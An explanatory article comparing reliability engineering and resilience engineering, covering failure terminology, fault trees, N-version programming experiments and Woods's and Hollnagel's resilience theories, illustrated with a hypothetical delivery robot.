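# Reliability Engineering and Resilience Engineering: How They Fit Together, and How Both Apply to Autonomous Systems with Machine Learning

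## What do reliability, robustness and resilience mean?

Reliability engineers try to stop disturbances from causing failures, either by preventing faults or by building systems that tolerate them. Resilience engineers expect some disturbances to cause failures anyway, including some that nobody foresaw, so they prepare a system and the people around it to respond, recover and adapt. Engineers and safety researchers apply both approaches to aircraft, power stations, hospitals and computer networks, and more recently to machines that act on the output of trained models. The two fields share most of their vocabulary but use some terms differently.

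A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels along the pavements of a town. A connector in its forward camera works loose. The designers knew that cameras fail and fitted a spare, so the software switches over and the parcel arrives on time. A week later, the robot turns into a street flooded by a burst water main. All its parts work, but the designers did not consider floods, and the driving software has only its usual instruction to keep to the pavement, which is now under thirty centimetres of water.

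Both events are disturbances, meaning events inside or outside a system that threaten its functioning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the terms many engineers use for what follows a disturbance. A fault is the cause of an error, here the loose connector. An error is the part of the system's state that is wrong because of the fault, such as a blank image in memory. A failure occurs when the service the user receives departs from correct service. Many errors never lead to a failure, and this one did not because the robot had a spare camera. Without it, the robot would have stopped halfway down the street, and that stop would have been the failure. A disruption is the loss of capability that follows when nothing contains the disturbance, here the hours in which the robot would have delivered nothing.

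The flood is harder to classify, because nothing broke. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a service can also fail because the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. A robot that drives into the water may comply with every line of its specification and still have failed, in which case the fault is in the specification.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated time under stated conditions, and the spare camera raises it. Robustness is the ability to keep working under a known range of disturbances, such as heavy rain and puddles up to five centimetres deep, which are known because the team tested them. Resilience is the ability to respond to a disruption, recover from it and adapt, even when nobody anticipated it. In the flooded street, resilience might mean that the robot stops on a dry step and reports its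 position, an operator steers it out by remote control, a dispatcher sends the remaining parcels by van, and the design team adds standing water to its tests the following month. Most of this resilience comes from people rather than the robot. Once the team has done its work, another flood of that depth falls within the known range and becomes a test of robustness.

Reliability and resilience are better distinguished by whether the designers foresaw an event than by where it came from. Fraunhofer IKS's *Understanding resilience* (2022), an essay from a German research institute for safe software, distinguishes them mainly by origin. In its account, reliability tends to concern internal problems such as faulty components and programming faults, while resilience concerns changes in a system's surroundings that force it to change its own behaviour. That fits the robot's two mornings but not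 every case. A stone thrown up by a lorry can break a camera, and the usual definition of reliability already includes environmental conditions. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), which deals with AI spread across sensors, gateways and local servers, roughly follows the distinction based on foresight: reliability work lowers the probability of failure, fault tolerance handles failure modes defined in advance, and resilience adds anticipation, adaptation and recovery under uncertain conditions, including deliberate attacks.

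### What a reliability figure has to state

The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, keeps an online vocabulary called Electropedia. The entry Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) covers the ability to perform as required, without failure, over a given interval and under given conditions. A companion entry in Electropedia turns the ability into a number, the reliability function R(t). If T is the time of the first failure, and the item works at the start, then

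R(t) = P(T > t),

the probability that the item is still performing as required, without having failed, at time t. The function can only fall as t grows.

A claim that a delivery robot is "99.9% reliable" is meaningless unless the manufacturer specifies what counts as a failure (a late parcel, a stop that requires human help, or only a collision), the operating conditions and the period. The period alone can change the figure substantially. If the robot has a 99.9% chance of completing one trip without a failure, and trips fail independently of one another, its chance of completing 300 trips in a row without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%.

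The definition of failure is often the hardest part of a reliability claim to agree on. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires every reliability claim to include a failure definition, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. It also counts a generative model as having behaved reliably if the model detects a gap in its own reasoning and refers the case to a person. By the same logic, a delivery robot that stops at the water's edge and calls its operator has succeeded, though the customer waiting for the parcel may count this as a failure.

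Electropedia allows the interval to be measured in operating cycles or distance instead of time, provided that the unit is clear, and Pan and colleagues add task-hours and tool calls for AI systems. Exposure is the amount of use against which engineers count failures. Engineers can tell little about reliability from a count of incidents without the exposure, because ten stranded robots would be alarming after a hundred trips but unremarkable after a million.

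The usual measure of reliability for machines that are repaired and returned to service is the mean time between failures (MTBF). Electropedia's *mean operating time between failures* (2015) counts only operating time, whereas Electropedia's *time between failures* (2015) includes time out of service, so a buyer comparing two manufacturers' figures needs to know which definition each uses. If failures occur at a constant rate, only about 37 in 100 robots with an MTBF of 1,000 hours will run for 1,000 hours without a failure.

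MTTR is the mean time to restore service after a failure. It has also stood for "mean time to repair" and "mean time to recovery", but Electropedia's *mean time to restoration* (2015) marks both as deprecated. Availability is the share of time that a system can deliver its service, and it depends on how often failures occur and how long they last. A system can have high availability and low reliability, or the reverse. A robot that freezes once an hour and restarts in two seconds is available more than 99.9% of the time but is very unreliable. One that runs for eleven months without a fault and then spends a month in the workshop is available for only about 92% of the year.

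### Where the two disciplines came from

Reliability took on a technical meaning just after the First World War, when engineers compared the safety of one-, two- and four-engine aeroplanes by accidents per hour of flight. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace the next step to the German V-1 missile. The first ten reportedly all exploded on the launching pad or came down too soon, despite careful work on the quality of the parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser, whom the project called in, worked out that when a system needs every component to work, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities, assuming they fail independently. A missile that needs 200 parts, each working 99% of the time, would therefore work only about 13% of the time.

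Electronics made unreliability a widespread problem. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* (2006) says that statistics and mass production made the discipline possible, and that the unreliable vacuum tube sped its arrival. It identifies the founding document as a 1957 report by AGREE, a US military advisory group on the reliability of electronic equipment. Over the next two decades, the emphasis moved from single components to whole systems and their availability and safety. Much of the demand came from missiles and then from the American crewed space programme.

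Nuclear power tested the limits of such calculations. From the late 1960s, American regulators and reactor makers argued about the chance that a routine upset would coincide with a failed emergency shutdown. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that General Electric put it at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A number as small as General Electric's is hard to defend unless the backup systems fail independently, and they may not. Redundancy doesn't protect against a common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full attempt to calculate the risk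 of a reactor accident from the ways a reactor's parts could fail. It drew so much criticism that the regulator rejected part of it in 1979, but Wellock notes that it had identified weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

Resilience engineering is much younger than reliability engineering. Ohio State University's faculty profile *Woods, David* dates its beginnings to 2000–2003, when David Woods developed it as part of the response to several NASA accidents. He had spent decades studying how people work with automation in cockpits and control rooms. The best known of the accidents is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in February 2003. Woods's *How to Design a Safety Organization* points out that the Columbia investigation and an earlier one into failed Mars missions reached much the same diagnosis. Pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper", combined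 with poor feedback about shrinking safety margins, had led managers to accept riskier and riskier decisions without meaning to, a problem that more reliable components would not have solved.

A year later, fourteen safety researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, for the first symposium on the subject. In 2006, Woods, safety researcher Erik Hollnagel and system safety engineer Nancy Leveson published the field's founding book, *Resilience Engineering*.

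### Two communities with one name

The Söderköping group and its successors study how people and organisations at work, such as a control-room crew or a surgical team, cope when events depart from the plan. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* reflects this interest in its working definition of a resilient system as one that can adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance and so keep performing as required, under continuous stress as well as after a major mishap. Resilience in this sense includes adjusting in advance as well as recovering afterwards.

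Another community, mostly infrastructure and computer engineers, uses "resilience" for a property that they can design into a technical system and measure. Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, write for people who protect infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies. They infer resilience from a performance curve, a plot of how well a system does its job from shortly before a disruption until after it has recovered. In the case of the flooded street, someone from the Söderköping tradition would interview the operator and the dispatcher about how they improvised, while an infrastructure engineer would plot deliveries per hour from the burst main until the fleet was back to normal.

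The name alone does not reveal which of these a writer means, and the confusion goes well beyond two camps. Mentges and colleagues cite a review that compared 251 definitions of resilience. Yu, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience of Complex Systems and Networks*, treat resilience engineering as just one of four schools, beside others such as robust control. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, sorts the uses by idea:

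- rebound from trauma and return to equilibrium;
- a synonym for robustness;
- graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch performance when events go beyond what people planned for;
- network architectures that can keep adapting to new surprises as conditions change.

Graceful extensibility is the opposite of brittleness, which is a sudden collapse of performance at or just beyond the conditions a system was designed for. It has to keep a unit from reaching saturation, the point at which the unit has used up its capacity to respond while demands keep growing. For example, a remote operator who can guide one robot out of the water would reach saturation if thirty were stranded at once.

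Even a single author's use of these terms can change. The 2004 taxonomy that Laprie wrote with Avižienis lists "resilience" as a synonym for fault tolerance. Four years later, according to Fraunhofer IKS, Laprie defined it as "the persistence of dependability when facing changes", including changes that nobody could foresee. Dependability is the umbrella term for the qualities that let people justifiably trust a system. In Electropedia, resilience is part of dependability, or overlaps with it, only in some cases. AI standards also differ. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) compares two international drafts, one that treats robustness as a broad property that includes reliability and resilience, and another that treats robustness as part of reliability.

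### What a trained model is

A trained model is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Developers start with a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers, run examples through it, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust the numbers until the outputs match the examples well. Predictive models turn an input into a label, a score or a forecast. The robot's vision model, for example, might label each patch of a camera image as pavement, road, wall or person. It contains no definition of pavement that an engineer could check. Unless its developers add a way to abstain, it also returns labels for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data.

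A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If the training images show only dry or wet streets, floodwater is a distribution shift, and the model may well label its smooth brown surface as pavement. An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered to make a model go wrong, such as a pattern stuck to a wall so that the robot mistakes the wall for open ground. The operating domain is the set of conditions under which a system is designed and approved to work, such as the pavements of one town in daylight and at walking speed. When the robot leaves that domain, or its software can no longer rely on the main function, it needs a fallback, which is a simpler or safer mode or a handover to a person.

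The older vocabulary still fits, though imperfectly. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, a gap in the training data can reasonably be called a dormant fault, one that causes no error until a street floods. The spare camera doesn't help, because both cameras capture the water clearly but feed the same model, which mislabels both images. This is a common-cause failure. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which no part is obviously broken. A maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

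Trained models also change more often than most machinery. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) points out that wear, usage and maintenance change the reliability of any machine, and that reliability changes faster in AI systems because their data and environments change. Reliability growth is the fall in failure rate as engineers find and correct faults. Correcting a trained model may mean retraining it, which can change its behaviour on streets where it used to do well. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change of model, prompt or tool and to retest whatever it affects, because the evidence gathered on the old version may no longer hold.

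## How does reliability engineering prevent and tolerate failures?

Reliability engineers use methods that Avižienis and colleagues sort into four "means" of dependability:

- fault prevention keeps faults from occurring or entering the system;
- fault tolerance keeps the service correct although faults are present;
- fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults;
- fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will appear and what harm they will do.

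For the delivery robot, a connector that locks shut is prevention and the spare camera is tolerance. Shaking each robot on a test bench and fixing whatever comes loose is removal, and estimating how many robots will lose a camera next year is forecasting. Prevention and tolerance enable a system to deliver its service, while removal and forecasting give people grounds for confidence that it can. That confidence is much harder to justify when failures have to be very rare.

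Whether a fix counts as fault tolerance or repair depends on what the system includes. Avižienis and colleagues call it repair if it needs an outside agent, such as a technician. If the system includes the robot and its workshop, the technician is part of the system, and the same fix counts as fault tolerance. Much of what resilience engineers study happens within this wider system.

### Finding failures on paper

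*Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues, 2026) describes the bathtub curve, the pattern in which a large population of identical hardware parts tends to fail. The failure rate starts high because of manufacturing defects, settles to a roughly constant level during the parts' useful life, and rises again as they wear out. Manufacturers can therefore prevent many failures by running new units before shipping them and replacing old parts before they wear out.

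Software doesn't wear out. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) points out that its faults are present from the start, and that failures look random only because the inputs arrive unpredictably. Some preventive practices still apply. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends simple designs that differ as little as possible from trusted ones. Safety margins are harder to apply to software. An engineer can make a bridge strong enough for twice the expected load, but most software has no equivalent of load.

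Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. A team lists the ways each part can fail and traces each one to its effect on the whole system. The team then records how anyone would notice and what would prevent or limit the damage. Part of the robot's table might look like this, with a last row adapted from the version that Pan and colleagues drew up for AI systems:

| Failure mode | Typical cause | Effect on the robot | Warning sign | Control |
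|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera goes blank | Loose connector | None while the spare works | Black or frozen image | Switch to the spare |
| Camera power supply fails | Water in the housing | Loses both cameras | Falling voltage | A separate supply for each camera |
| Brake does not hold | Worn pads | Cannot stop | Longer stopping distances | Replace pads at a fixed mileage |
| Vision model mislabels the street | Conditions unlike the training data | Drives where it should not | Images drift away from the training data | Retest the model; refer doubtful cases to a person |

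A fault tree runs the other way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook*, issued in 1981, presents it as a deductive method. The analyst starts from one unwanted event and works down to the combinations of smaller events that could produce it. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to happen. Here is a tree for one occasion on which a person steps in front of the robot, with invented probabilities:

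- The robot fails to stop (OR)
  - the brake fails: 0.0001
  - the robot has no working camera (OR)
    - the shared power supply fails: 0.0005
    - both cameras fail (AND)
      - the main camera fails: 0.01
      - the spare camera fails: 0.01

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. This tree has three: the brake alone, the power supply alone, and the two cameras together. If the basic events are independent and rare, the analyst can multiply within each cut set and add the results:

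P(fails to stop) ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0005 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0007.

The power supply accounts for five-sevenths of the total. Adding a third camera would lower the total only to about 0.0006, while giving each of the two cameras its own supply would lower it to about 0.0002. Comparisons like this are often more useful than the total because they can hold even when the inputs contain a fair amount of error.

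According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from using quantitative risk analysis. NASA relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### How much a spare is worth

Suppose that a system has three channels, that any one of them can do the job, and that each fails on 1 demand in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability

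0.01³ = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three. The shared cause strikes with probability 0.001, and each channel fails for its own reasons with probability 0.009, so

P(all three fail) ≈ 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000.

The system is a thousand times more likely to fail than first calculated. A fourth channel would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too. If shared causes accounted for a hundredth of channel failures instead of a tenth, the system would be about ten times less likely to fail.

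Designers therefore try to keep redundant channels separate. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults are independent if the channels have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. Designers can still miss a shared cause of failure. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper on redundant software, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

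Separation does nothing about design faults, since three copies of the same program will make the same mistake on the same input. N-version programming, which Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed in the late 1970s, tries to solve this by having separate teams write different programs from one specification. The programs run side by side and a voter takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on a fraction p of inputs, and fail independently, at least two will fail on the same input about 3p² of the time. A system built from versions that each fail once in 10,000 inputs would then fail about three times in 100 million.

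### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that programs written independently would fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, which required a good deal of geometry. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

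Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher. A shared university education does not explain the excess either, since the common faults turned up at both universities.

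Four of the students had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles where the specification asked them to compare the angles. This is harmless in exact arithmetic but gives wrong results in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Littlewood and Strigini give a further reason why versions fail together, which applies even when nobody copies anyone's error. Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on half of those, chosen independently, and that no version fails on anything else. Each version then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of them, but they actually do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

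The result started a long dispute with Avižienis, later the lead author of the dependability taxonomy, and three of his former students. They blamed the result on a casual classroom process, inadequate testing and too small a problem. They also cited their own study of six flight-control programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no test of independence in that study. Two programs can fail on the same input without having identical faults, so a count of matching faults could not show whether the programs failed independently. They added that the other study's 64-page specification had dictated many of the algorithms and so left little room for diversity.

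A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, then analysed 20 further programs and, according to Knight and Leveson, reached the same conclusion they had. The group's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, notes that independent failures among parts that physically wear out are no reason to expect programs to fail independently. Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on the narrow question of independence.

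They acknowledged that they had not shown voting to be useless. In their data, single versions failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while groups of three that voted failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed on about one. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also finds clear evidence of some gain over a single version. An engineer can reasonably expect diverse software to improve reliability, but can't calculate by how much by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

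AI coding agents make extra versions easy to produce, which has revived the question of whether separately written versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models working through five coding tools and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests and were then tested on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents had computed the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different programming language or tool did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs.

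Voting among three programs cut the average from 387 failures per million inputs to 131, and Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the method. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one bad program caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Without it, the other 47 programs averaged about 173. Voting suppressed that program's failures very well but was much less effective against errors that many programs shared. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs.

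### Learning from failures

Faults that get past the design stage have to be found in testing and use. Many organisations do this with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Someone records each failure and its circumstances, an engineer looks for the cause, and the team changes the design or procedure, then checks whether that kind of failure has become rarer. This last step is easy to skip, and it requires a record of how much the system has operated, such as the distance a fleet of vehicles has driven.

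A reliability growth model turns this record into an estimate. The usual starting point is a Poisson process, in which failures arrive at random at a rate λ(t) that can change with exposure t. The expected number of failures between t and t + s is the area under the rate curve,

M = ∫ λ(u) du, taken from t to t + s,

and the chance of no failure in that stretch is e^(−M). If λ falls as the team corrects faults, reliability is growing. Suppose that the robot fleet's failure rate falls from 10 per 1,000 km to 2 per 1,000 km. The chance of covering the next 500 km without a failure then rises from e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, to e⁻¹, or 37%. Pan and colleagues extend the approach to trained models by treating retraining as a repair.

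Reliability growth usually slows as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This is probably because faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so debugging removes them first and leaves those that rarely cause failures. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

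Most growth models also assume that every fix works, or that bad fixes average out. This assumption is a weakness for safety-critical systems, because a fix can introduce a fault worse than the original. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

### What failure-free testing can prove

In a demonstration test, engineers stop correcting the system and try to show that it is good enough. If the true probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

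(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a robot completes 300 deliveries without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1 delivery in 100. Showing a rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 deliveries without a failure, or about 4,700 if one fails. These figures hold only if the deliveries are independent and typical of real use, and the system stays the same throughout the test.

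For failures measured by time, the bound is about 3/T after T failure-free hours. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that this still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Demonstrating that a system meets the requirement by the 3/T rule would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation on a single test copy.

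Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing a stricter target would need, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. To expect to see one failure, testers would have to run a single copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Testing is still impractical with growth models. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability had fallen below 1 in 1,000 per input by the sixth bug in the record. To reach the target, the developers would have to find and remove 23 bugs, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Testing is practical for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing would take about 16 months.

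Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by asking what a person should believe after a clean run. For someone with no earlier evidence, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For the same chance of a billion more failure-free hours, it must first run a billion hours without failure. If testers have time for only 1,000 hours, they can't end up strongly confident that the system will run for a million hours without failure unless they were nearly that confident before testing.

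Testing several diverse versions to a modest level and multiplying their failure rates can mislead an honest tester, as Butler and Finelli show. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, coincident failures would occur about once in several billion hours. If the true rate were instead once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely pass without a coincident failure, and the testers would conclude that the versions were independent.

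Other evidence of reliability helps somewhat. A company's record counts, but if all ten of its earlier projects succeeded and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next will fail. A proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Extremely reliable software is still possible. The Bell telephone switches in the United States were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. People knew how reliable the switches were because many copies had already been in service.

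### Where the calculations can go wrong

A fault tree's result accounts only for the events that someone thought to include. The braking robot's tree leaves out the vision model, so its result would still be 0.0007 if the model failed to recognise people in raincoats. Paglioni and colleagues say that FMEA and quantitative risk assessment both assume that component failures spread upwards to the system. They argue that component-based methods begin to break down when many parts from different domains interact and depend tightly on other systems. Autonomous machines clearly fit this description, a point that critics of static fault trees have emphasised.

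Past reliability also predicts future reliability only if operating conditions stay the same. A robot's 3,000 deliveries without a failure in summer are weak evidence of how it will perform on ice. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for converting a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another, because nobody could say how much harder one set of inputs was than another. The system has to stay the same too, which is a problem for software that its developers update every few weeks.

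The assumption about dependence can matter more than any other. In the three-channel example, changing only the shared fraction raised the estimated probability of failure from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, and nobody can measure that fraction directly when failures are rare. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of AI components without evidence that they fail independently, particularly since agents built on the same model have tended strongly to fail together. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them or make them less likely. They thought software might need equivalent techniques, which they did not expect to be simple.

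## How does resilience engineering prepare a system to respond and adapt?

A fault tree covers only the events that somebody thought to include. Resilience engineers assume that every such list is incomplete. They prepare for the missing events by making sure that people can notice trouble early, depart from the plan, and find the spare capacity to do so. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) calls this readiness adaptive capacity, the potential to change how a system works as events change. This capacity has to exist before anyone needs it. For example, a delivery company that may need a second remote operator during a flood has to train that person beforehand.

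### Four kinds of preparation

The four senses of resilience that Woods (2015) distinguished need different preparations. For the delivery company, they might look like this:

| Sense | What the system does | In the flooded town | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returns to its earlier level of service | Deliveries per hour are back to normal by evening | Spare robots, vans and technicians |
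| Robustness | Keeps working under a disturbance that its designers planned for | Robots drive through shallow puddles | Sealed motors and tests in standing water |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretches its performance beyond what anyone planned for | Operators steer robots out by hand, and a dispatcher borrows vans | Spare staff time and permission to improvise |
| Sustained adaptability | Keeps its ability to adapt over years of change | The company revises its routes, tests and staffing as floods become more common | People with time to question methods that still seem to work |

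Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* presents all four as outcomes that military planners want from their systems. An organisation can have some without the others. If the delivery company improvises its way through a flood every spring without ever changing its routes, it rebounds well but has little sustained adaptability.

### Why every unit runs out of capacity

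Woods published his theory of graceful extensibility in 2018. He derives ten general statements from two assumptions, that resources are finite and that conditions keep changing. He calls the statements "proto-theorems", since researchers still have to test them. The core of the argument has five steps:

1. Every unit, whether a person, a team or a whole company, has limited staff, time and equipment, so it can handle only a limited range of events.
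2. Because conditions change, some events will fall near or beyond the edge of that range.
3. Each event uses up some of the unit's "capacity for manoeuvre", its remaining room to respond. When none is left, the unit is saturated.
4. No unit can hold enough reserve for every event, so it will sometimes need capacity from its neighbours.
5. The neighbours have to see the risk of saturation in time and be willing to give up some of their own capacity.

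Some surprises arise only because people misjudge how often an event occurs. In *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview in the software magazine *Increment*, Woods mentions that Hurricane Harvey brought Houston its third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years. If that label were accurate for a single location and the years were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 1 in 125 million. Either the label was wrong or the floods hit different parts of the city, and better statistics could show which. Woods is more concerned with "model surprise", in which people's understanding of their system no longer matches the world. For example, medical guidelines before the COVID-19 pandemic called for an aggressive response to low blood oxygen, but doctors treating the new disease had to learn that this could be excessive.

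The timing of a request for help can matter as much as its size. Suppose a remote operator can free six robots an hour and a flood strands nine an hour, so the queue grows by three an hour. A second operator would take an hour to arrive and double the rate to twelve. If the first operator calls for help at once, three robots are waiting when the second arrives, and together they clear the queue in another hour. If the first operator calls only when twelve robots are waiting, fifteen are waiting by the time help arrives, and the queue takes until ten hours after the flood began to clear.

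Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls this pattern decompensation. A unit runs out of capacity because it responds too slowly to keep up with events, and the remedy is to anticipate the shortage. Adaptation also breaks down when groups work at cross-purposes, for example when one depot clears its own streets by sending stranded robots to another depot's overloaded workshop. Better coordination reduces that risk. Organisations can also get stuck in outdated approaches because they explain away evidence that the world has changed, as NASA did before the loss of Columbia.

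A unit gives something up when it helps a neighbour. According to Woods, units do this when they trust one another to return the favour, which he calls reciprocity. People close to the problem also need enough initiative to act without waiting for instructions. Managers can suppress initiative by threatening to punish anyone whose improvisation turns out badly, but if they give no direction, groups may work against one another. Woods leaves resilience engineers to work out how to balance initiative and direction. His theory gives good reasons to keep a reserve but no way to calculate how large it should be.

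### What happens when an emergency department fills up

A hospital emergency department can cope with a bad evening on its own, but Woods told Increment that after an accident with many casualties, it needs staff, space and faster tests from the rest of the hospital. Back, Ross and colleagues (2017) examined how such help works when a department is under pressure in *Emergency Department Escalation in Theory and Practice*. They analysed 12 escalation policies from Britain's National Health Service, which set out what staff should do when there are too many patients or too few beds. Two researchers then spent 104 hours over 16 months observing the emergency department at St Thomas' Hospital in London.

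The policies contained 92 actions, many of which relied on staff or space that the department did not have when it was busy. On one occasion, it took about half an hour to coordinate nurses sent from elsewhere in the hospital. Three of them lacked the qualifications or experience to give intravenous infusions, so an experienced nurse had to leave triage to do it. Requests to other departments usually produced no extra doctors. In the evenings, staff sometimes chose not to declare an escalation even when there were enough patients to require one, because they expected little response.

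A simpler measure, the board round, sometimes worked better. The doctors meet briefly, and each reports which patients could be admitted to a ward or sent home. Once, when the department had reached the threshold for outside help, the doctors found in a board round that a third of the patients were ready to leave, so staff no longer needed to ask for help. On another busy day, a nurse suggested a board round, but the doctor in charge was treating a complex case and did not want to stop. The department was probably too close to saturation to hold the board round that might have relieved it.

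These observations support Woods's claim that a unit can't rely on its own capacity, but they also show that borrowed capacity can add work before it removes any. A hospital that plans to lend nurses to its emergency department should therefore train them in the department's routines beforehand. Morrison (2024), in *Dynamics of How Adaptive Practices Bring Resilience to Emergency Departments*, used fieldwork in a busy department to build a computer simulation, in which improvisation by front-line staff helped keep the department running when several very sick patients arrived at once. The simulation shows how improvisation could work, but the size of any benefit depends on the model's assumptions.

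### Hollnagel's four abilities

Erik Hollnagel, one of the field's founders, divides resilience into four abilities. Yu, Schoon and colleagues (2020), in *Toward General Principles for Resilience Engineering*, describe them in roughly these terms:

- **Respond** to regular and irregular disruptions, using prepared actions and some room to adapt them.
- **Monitor** both the system and its surroundings, so that the delivery company watches the rainfall as well as its robots' batteries.
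- **Anticipate** possible failures and act before they happen.
- **Learn** from experience, and change what people monitor and how they respond.

The abilities depend on one another. If the company monitors rainfall but has not prepared a response, its staff cannot stop the robots from driving into the water. If it responds well but does not learn from the emergency, it will face the same one next year.

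The Resilience Analysis Grid is Hollnagel's method for assessing the four abilities. Analysts write questions about each ability to suit the organisation, and staff rate how well the organisation does on each question. For the ability to respond, the delivery company might ask which events it has prepared for, when it last revised that list, and how quickly a second operator can start work. Analysts usually plot the ratings on a star-shaped chart and repeat the exercise later to see what has changed. Because the ratings are opinions, a confident team can score well and still respond badly to a flood soon afterwards. The grid is better suited to finding a neglected ability than to comparing two companies.

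Monitoring and anticipating may be easier to overlook than responding and learning. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish neonatal intensive care unit where staff met each afternoon to discuss how they had succeeded that day. Their accounts contained many examples of responding and learning, fewer of anticipating, and only one of monitoring. This may be because people remember what they did about a problem better than the routine watching that revealed it.

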